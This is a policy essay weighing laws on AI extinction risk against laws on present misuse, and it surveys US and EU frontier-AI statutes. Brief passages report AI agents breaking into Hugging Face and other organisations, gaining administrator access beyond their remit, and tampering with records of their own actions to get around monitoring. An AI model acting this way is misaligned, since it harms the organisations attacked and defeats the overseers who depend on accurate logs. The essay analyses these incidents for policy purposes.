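A new law makes the careful developer safer, lowering its risk to 0.8%, but slows it down, so that its chance of winning falls to 65%. The overall risk is now

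0.65 × 0.8% + 0.35 × 3% ≈ 1.6%.

The law had its intended effect on the company it covered, but it left everyone in slightly more danger. With these invented numbers, the law reduces the overall danger only if it raises the rival's chance of winning by less than about seven percentage points.

The result changes if the rival learns from the safety work. If the careful developer publishes its methods and the rival's own risk falls from 3% to 2%, the overall risk drops to about 1.2%, even with the lost lead. The rival may also be no more careless than the developer making the complaint. Each company in a race can describe the others as reckless, and Shulman and Thornley note that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. A legislator should therefore ask how many months the law would actually delay a developer, and treat the developer's answer with some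 suspicion.

This objection is strong against long reviews but much weaker against cheap tests. It also favours rules that don't slow development, such as requiring stronger protection against model theft or, as Gan proposes, taking a share of computing power from customers. The fraud bill hardly affects the race, which is an advantage for anyone who thinks the race is close.

### Precautionary and worst-case rules

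All these calculations need probabilities that nobody can verify. Some decision rules are meant to work without them, or at least with less precise ones.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, is useless because every option carries some risk, including regulation. Applied to AI, it would forbid both releasing a model that might help a terrorist and holding back a model that might cure a disease. Sunstein is more sympathetic to a narrower rule for catastrophes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he writes that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is disastrous, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much.

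Taken literally, maximin can't choose between the two bills, although it appears to favour the bill on releases. Extinction is the worst possible outcome whichever bill the legislature passes, since the law on releases might fail. The rule would favour only a measure that made extinction impossible, and even a complete national ban on advanced AI might not do that while other countries continued developing it.

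A related rule, minimax regret, has the opposite problem. Under this rule, the legislature chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Failing to pass a law that would have prevented extinction is a far greater mistake than wasting $10 billion, so the rule clearly favors the bill on releases. But it also favors any other $10 billion scheme that might conceivably prevent extinction, however unlikely it is to work. Legislators couldn't use the rule to choose among such schemes, and following it consistently would soon use up the budget.

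The milder form of precaution that Vredenburgh considers doesn't specify whether to judge each model's risk or the combined risk of all of them. Suppose a country treats a 1% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and each of 200 model releases adds a chance of 1 in 10,000. Each release is far below the limit, but together they add almost 2%. Vredenburgh adds that a decision-maker can't look for an option that both views support, since they recommend opposite things. She expects politics and culture to decide which view prevails, and governments' response to climate change makes her doubt that they will take the longer view.

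A statute can address part of her objection by capping the total risk from all releases and giving each developer a share, much as some countries cap total emissions and divide the allowance among factories. But nobody can measure whether a model has used up 1 in 10,000 of a nation's allowance for extinction risk the way officials can measure a factory's emissions. Precaution is a good reason to have some duties before release, but legislators can't use it to decide how strict those duties should be or how much fraud to tolerate in the meantime.

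### Keeping options open

A developer that delays releasing a model can still release it next year, but one that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back. When only one choice is reversible, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because the developer may learn something that would change the decision.

Suppose a developer wants to publish an open-weight model, and there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden ability that would cause $200 billion of damage once copies were in circulation. The expected damage is $4 billion. Offering the model only on the developer's own servers for the first six months would cost users $2 billion. If that delay has a 75% chance of revealing the ability, if it exists, waiting prevents $3 billion of expected damage and is worth the cost. At a 25% chance, waiting prevents only $1 billion of expected damage, which is less than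 it costs.

Gan summarises economic research that reaches different conclusions about how fast to adopt a risky technology. In a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that adoption should be gradual if society learns about the risks as time passes. Joshua Gans finds that learning usually favours faster adoption if it comes mainly from using the technology. Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Testers can find out before release whether a model can attack a computer network, but nobody knew how criminals would use chatbots until criminals had them. Releasing a model on the developer's servers first allows some learning of both kinds.

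The value of keeping options open supports a modest version of the release bill that leaves room for a stricter one later. The modest version could require staged release for open-weight models, pay for public testers, and let a regulator suspend a release if evidence of danger appears. A legislature can repeal or tighten such a law with little loss, and an expiry date would force it to look at the evidence again. The fraud bill also produces knowledge because incident reports show what people do with AI, but those reports are less likely to show what a future model could do.

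Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the legislature could lose the chance to act in time. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed rule before anyone knows how well safety research works has only a small downside in most of the cases he tried. The downside is larger when safety research also makes AI more powerful, which is a real possibility and hard for a regulator to detect. His result gives some support to legislating early, as long as the legislature can revise the rule.

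### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's report sorts dangers by urgency and possible consequences, so it doesn't need to measure fraud and extinction on a single scale. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to stop it. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

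| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly, warn victims and stop the harm from spreading. | If the harm is hard to reverse, test before deployment and keep the means to intervene. |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time. | Track the effects over years and adjust how people use AI. |

The scheme places everyday fraud in the top left and AI-aided pandemics in the top right, so it recommends both bills. It also offers a sensible answer to anyone who thinks that monitoring could replace testing or the reverse. For research that could lead to superintelligence, the report advises caution in development as well as deployment until developers have shown that they can control it.

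The report is less helpful when the legislature can afford only one of the bills, because it doesn't rank the two top boxes, which are both urgent. It also sets no numerical thresholds. Whether extinction risk is urgent depends on how much time is left to act, so people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive may also disagree about where the risk belongs. Someone who expects it in three years would put the risk in the top right and want tests now. Someone who expects it in 2080 could put the risk in the bottom right, where the report recommends continued monitoring, and take up the fraud bill first. The report advises governments to review these positions regularly, since a danger seen only in tests can reach the public as capabilities spread, and better safeguards can make another danger routine.

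## Does acting on one danger leave the other worse or better controlled?

Cost-benefit analysis treats the two bills as independent, but acting on one danger may make the other easier or harder to control. Some critics say talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harm. If they are right, the bill on releases has a drawback that the earlier calculations left out. Other researchers think controlling present harm would also lower existential risk, which would give the bill on misuse an extra benefit.

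### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

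Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender made a stronger accusation that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They said corporate laboratories use pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while real people suffer wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. A *Nature* editorial had made a similar complaint in June, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial also argued that such narratives encourage nations to race each other and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

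In 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave two reasons in the magazine Undark why companies would want people to fear their products. Talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing biased or error-prone products, and saying that a technology could end the world makes it seem worth buying. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares this strategy with that of the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

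These motives are plausible, but they have little bearing on whether the danger is real. A drug company profits from warning people about a disease, but the disease may still be deadly. Motives matter more when only the company has seen the evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives the example of a much-repeated GPT-4 story that OpenAI published without mentioning the prompts and human interventions behind it. Legislators should discount such stories. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss because the victim detected it independently.

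*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that companies have often tried to restrict talk of danger. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements stopped employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could welcome vague warnings about the future while suppressing specific complaints about its own conduct. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

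Calo predicted that action on extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That describes some voluntary pledges well, but not a law that lets a regulator stop a release. He also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both signed a statement on extinction risk and warned that his company would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry's interests is therefore a good reason to distrust self-regulation, but not to reject binding duties that the companies would rather avoid.

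### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

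The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

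If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
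| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance.

The only figure that supports the distraction charge is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05), so it deserves some attention. But there was no fall in the third experiment, which was larger and in which each participant rated several statements about immediate harm rather than one. That experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain. Participants in all its groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm,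 and more likely to do so.

This is fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but we can infer little from it about the effect of years of such headlines. The published results also come from separate ratings, so someone can give two risks nine out of ten without choosing between them. A committee that gives one bill an extra day of hearings has to take that day from something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

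### What happens inside governments

The evidence about governments is much thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, even though he issued it in 2023, when extinction was in the news. The paper also cites steady or growing internet searches about AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. Its one clear example of a government meeting focused on existential risk is Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The paper justifies that focus by arguing that international meetings suit global problems, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution.

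These examples show that governments kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in all AI issues grew after the release of ChatGPT, so concern about bias could have risen even if concern about extinction drew some attention away from it.

Britain's House of Lords offers some evidence that legislators can consider both arguments without confusing them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee there called fears for human existence exaggerated and said these fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee still declined to rule out a catastrophe.

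*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* examined African governments and found almost the reverse of what the distraction charge predicts. Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan read 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. All 14 strategies strongly emphasised economic development, but Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as low in six. When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs. They hardly mentioned longer-term risks, including the concentration of power and AI systems with harmful goals.

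In these countries, then, enthusiasm for growth seems to compete with present harms for attention more than fear of extinction does. But most of them buy advanced AI rather than develop it, so their legislators face less pressure over frontier models than those in Washington or Brussels. Iluobe and Selvan studied governments' public statements, and they warn that these may not reflect what governments do. For example, a government can publish a strategy that promises to fight disinformation without funding any investigators.

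Nobody appears to have compared committee hours, budgets or prosecutions before and after a legislature took up extinction risk. Researchers could track how many staff work on AI-related fraud in states that passed a law on frontier models and in similar states that didn't. Until someone does this, the worry that attention to extinction risk distracts from present misuse is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. A legislator can guard against such distraction simply by giving the misuse office its own budget line.

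### From polluted information to a blackout

The opposite claim is that fighting misuse also protects humanity's future. Its best support is the accumulative hypothesis that small harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism with systems analysis, the study of how a system's parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts and grows through feedback. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

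She sets her illustration in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of nearly everything people do. Several problems have been growing for years. The second column shows what the bill on misuse might do about each.

| What has gone wrong by 2040 | What the bill on misuse could do |
|---|---|
| Personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. | Stop some organised campaigns, though a lot of propaganda is legal. |
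| Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. | Catch some of the attackers. Security standards for the devices would probably do more. |
| Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. | Catch some users, but perhaps too late. |
| Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. | Nothing. |
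| Governments and companies watch people constantly, and people censor themselves. | Nothing, and monitoring might make it worse. |
| The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology and finance. | Nothing. |

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots follow. After years of fakes, people don't believe what their governments tell them, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Countries occupied with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

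The misuse bill would act on only some of these causes, and how much that helps depends on how they combine. If collapse requires several steps, modest improvements at each add up. Suppose collapse requires both a successful attack on the grids and a society too divided to recover. If the bill makes the attack 10% less likely and the failure to recover 5% less likely, the risk of collapse falls by 14.5%, because 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

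Suppose instead that any one of five pressures is enough to divide society, and that each has an independent 30% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, and eliminating one pressure only reduces it to 76%. For example, unemployment could still divide a country whose government had defeated organised disinformation.

Kasirzadeh's scenario contains both patterns, and nobody knows which is more important. Either way, the type of misuse matters a great deal. Her scenario includes attacks on infrastructure and campaigns to destroy public trust. Investment scams ruin their victims, but it is hard to see how they would stop countries from restoring electricity. A legislator who claims that the misuse bill reduces existential risk should therefore expect the bill's office to spend much of its time on problems other than ordinary fraud.

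### Do Kasirzadeh's replies succeed?

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of how quickly a local problem can now disrupt the whole world.

This shows that a modern collapse could be global, but the hypothesis also requires it to be permanent. Covid-19 is an awkward example because the world recovered, and international connections helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines. Her reply would be stronger if it were that when past civilisations fell, others survived elsewhere and could later trade with the survivors or resettle the land, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave no outsiders to do so. But survivors would still have books, tools and people who remembered how things worked. The scenario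 includes the claim that recovery might be impossible, but no explanation of what would prevent it over several centuries.

She also considers the objection that her model is too complex to track or test. She replies that its complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too. She adds that researchers could look for early warnings and simulate how harms interact.

The reply only partly succeeds, because a model can be realistic and still impossible to test. Early warnings require thresholds, and Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still need better methods for recognising when disruptions become critical. Without such methods, supporters could treat a fall in public trust as confirming the hypothesis and a rise as merely delaying the collapse. But researchers can test individual steps, such as whether exposure to fakes lowers trust in genuine news, and engineers already study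 how the failure of one power station spreads through a grid. The decisive hypothesis is no easier to test as a whole, so this objection gives no reason to prefer it.

Another argument for relying on ordinary regulation is that AI will cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, governments already have good reasons to restrain such people, so they needn't spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* answers that regulators may have to study those scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness are dangerous. OpenAI's July tests are a good example. Restarting them after an intrusion was ordinary carelessness, but to see how dangerous it was, somebody had to take seriously the idea that AI agents might use a message board to plan together.

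### Tools that serve both aims

Even hostile exchanges about priorities contain some agreement. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including ways of marking synthetic media. It also called for laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs. Outside testers could use the same documents to look for dangerous abilities.

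Incident reporting is perhaps the measure most likely to serve both bills. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations, but the weaknesses the models exploited would be just as useful to a criminal. A single office could collect both kinds of report if the law defined an incident by what happened and didn't require proof that a person meant harm. To help with accumulative risk as well, the office would need to publish trends in smaller harms, which a law covering only serious incidents would miss.

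Laws can also require developers to protect a model's parameters, or weights, against theft. Developers can't monitor stolen copies, so better security helps keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile governments. The same security measures would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers, which is a realistic precaution now that OpenAI's agents have gained administrator access to part of the company's research network. These measures offer no protection once a developer has published the weights.

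Employees often know about problems long before officials do. In late May, about seven weeks before the attack, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet. Legal protection for whistleblowers could help both an employee who thinks a test result is being hidden and one whose managers ignore a fraud ring because its accounts bring in money. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements suggests a simple rule that would void any contract forbidding staff to speak to a regulator. But whistleblowers can report only what they have noticed, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed its incidents.

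Government officials have to understand the documents that all of these tools produce. An official who can read an agent's logs can both judge a developer's safety case and help the police with an AI-run hacking campaign. Research methods can transfer too. Kasirzadeh observes that interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces a given output, first served people worried about unfair decisions and now also serves people worried about existential risk.

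### Where the aims compete

Both bills need the same technical staff, so work on one can also take time from the other. Suppose a government has 20 specialists, who provide 240 months of work a year. Reviewing a frontier model before release takes 12 of those months, and developers submit 12 models a year. The reviews take 144 months, leaving 96 for misuse. If a misuse investigation takes two months of work, the specialists can complete 48 a year, compared with 120 if they did no reviews.

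A bigger budget would solve the shortage of machine-learning specialists only slowly, because AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them more. Fighting fraud adds less to the shortage than fighting hacking does, since most fraud work is tracing payments and finding suspects, which needs detectives more than machine-learning experts. A legislature could therefore fund fraud investigators immediately and hire specialists for both bills as they become available.

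Developers face a similar choice about their research. Someone worried about present harm might ask them to remove biased and abusive material from training data. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that, on some views of existential risk, this work would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Surveillance creates a more serious conflict, because using it against misuse can itself cause accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance until democratic institutions weaken. Democracies are also at risk, and she cites phone hacking aimed at opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. She also cites research showing that people change their behaviour when they merely believe somebody is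 watching.

A law that requires AI companies to search private conversations and identify their users would create a system that a later government could abuse. The danger is smaller if officials need a court order for each case and can't search the records freely. Testing a model before release requires far less information about its users. Supporters of the bill on releases seldom mention this advantage.

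The bill on releases leaves a different gap because it covers a few large developers, while much present harm comes from the organisations that use AI. Hanna and Bender complain of wrongful arrests by police, discrimination in housing and health care, and employers whose software underpays workers. The systems involved may be small, cheap and years old, so tests of frontier models would not catch these harms. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the largest models in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

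That is a good reason to pass a second law for deployers, but it doesn't make the largest models safer. The bill on misuse might not fill the gap either. A landlord whose software rejects applicants because of their race may not have intended to discriminate, and an office set up to catch people who deliberately use AI to do harm could decide that the case was outside its remit.

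## What have legislatures chosen, and for what reasons?

American and European legislatures have passed laws on both catastrophic risk and present misuse. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and the European Union (EU) also requires them to test their models. Congress has passed a law against sexual deepfakes, but by the start of December 2026 it had not passed one on frontier models.

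| Law | Danger addressed | Who must comply | Duties before release | Duties after release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
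| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, and file a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as California, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as New York, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
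| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks | Keep assessing risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
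| TAKE IT DOWN Act (United States), signed May 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, real or made with AI | Anyone who publishes them, and platforms that host users' content | None | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child; civil penalties for platforms |

The text of SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, never mentions extinction. It lists three ways a model could cause a catastrophe: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. Someone who rejects the decisive hypothesis could vote for these provisions, because the bill's threshold of 50 casualties is closer to the toll of a serious train crash than to extinction.

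The law also leaves out nearly all present misuse. Even if one model had caused all $893 million of the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded in 2025 in a single incident, the damage would have been below California's threshold.

The preamble to the EU's law lists weapons, hacking and loss of control among the systemic risks, alongside disinformation and discrimination, so a single risk assessment has to cover some present harms as well as possible catastrophes.

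### Which of these laws can stop a release?

None of the three state laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework and follow it. If the framework rules out releasing a model with certain abilities and the developer releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But the developer chooses what to promise, so it can write a vague framework, which is easier to obey than a strict one. It can also lower its standards later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

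New York's law is less strict than it first appears. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and the people to contact. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

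Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But the EU doesn't require developers to get approval before release, and a recall can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

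The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes the person who publishes the image and puts duties on the platform that hosts it. It doesn't require the developer of a "nudify" app to do anything, so it can't stop a release either.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California came close to a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes the main duties. Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place.

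The most important provision of *SB 1047* would have banned developers from releasing a model, or using it, even internally, for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The commentator thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that a critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and that developers would have had to take reasonable care rather than prove their models safe.

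Under the vetoed bill, the attorney general could have held developers liable for imminent threats to public safety as well as for actual harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This would have partly fixed a weakness of ordinary liability, because the state could have acted before a disaster that the developer could never pay for. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

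### Why Newsom vetoed it

After intense lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people would use a model. A large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.
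- It wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and the law needed to keep pace with them.

California's governor wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might need to act alone if Congress didn't. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. In practice, California dealt with known risks first in 2024, while its governor accepted that it would eventually need a law on catastrophe too.

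The governor's objection to the cost threshold was reasonable, since a cheaper model can match a much more expensive one within months. But it doesn't explain the difference between the bill he vetoed and SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. SB 53 also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and it places most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. It omits the vetoed bill's ban on risky releases, though the veto message never mentions that ban. The governor and the industry may have found a light duty on a crudely chosen group of companies easier to accept than a heavy one.

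### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. In its analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", with "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
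| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and published |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban on release and most other uses | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required every year from 2026 | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in testing |
| Companies renting out computing clusters | Had to check their customers | No duties |
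| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Reports to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, if the state funds it |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks, normally every three months. After the incidents of July 2026, that looks like one of the law's better choices. But the summaries are confidential, and SB 53 gives the state no power to suspend a model if a summary is alarming.

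According to the Assembly's earlier analysis, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. SB 53 partly follows that argument. It requires developers to produce evidence now but leaves a later legislature to decide whether to impose restrictions. This works well if the danger grows slowly enough for legislators to read the reports and respond, but it gives little protection against the abrupt event in the decisive hypothesis.

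### New York and Illinois

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the original penalties at up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

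Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law has no ban on risky releases, and its penalties are a tenth of the original ones. So the legislatures of both California and New York were willing to forbid some releases, but their governors' interventions led to laws without such a ban.

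The amended act still goes further than California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasises a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees. The office can write rules and require more information without a new statute, so New York could respond faster than California if the first reports are too vague.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it goes beyond the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

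The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier official version of the law, contains useful safeguards for these audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's requirements and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get a clean report for following it.

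The three states also share a narrow definition of the incidents developers must report. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it injured nobody and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. The most relevant remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack fits that category. A law intended to give early warning should clearly cover such a break-in, even if nobody gets hurt.

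### Congress agreed on deepfakes first

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It passed the Senate without opposition and the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. The harm was easy to understand, and victims could describe it to Congress. Civil-liberties groups largely accepted the aim but objected that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful images without checking the complaint.

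Congress has found it much harder to legislate on catastrophic risk. The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish information about frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would have covered OpenAI's July tests.

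The bill may change before it gets a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Few other proposals in Congress relate so closely to the argument that AI could cause a sudden catastrophe.

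The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced on 23 July, is simpler. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Keeping that ability would be useful even if no secretary ever ordered a shutdown. But the secretary could act only after an incident, which could be too late to prevent extinction.

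Senators have been discussing a third approach. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could also test the products. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and the duty's value depends largely on that definition.

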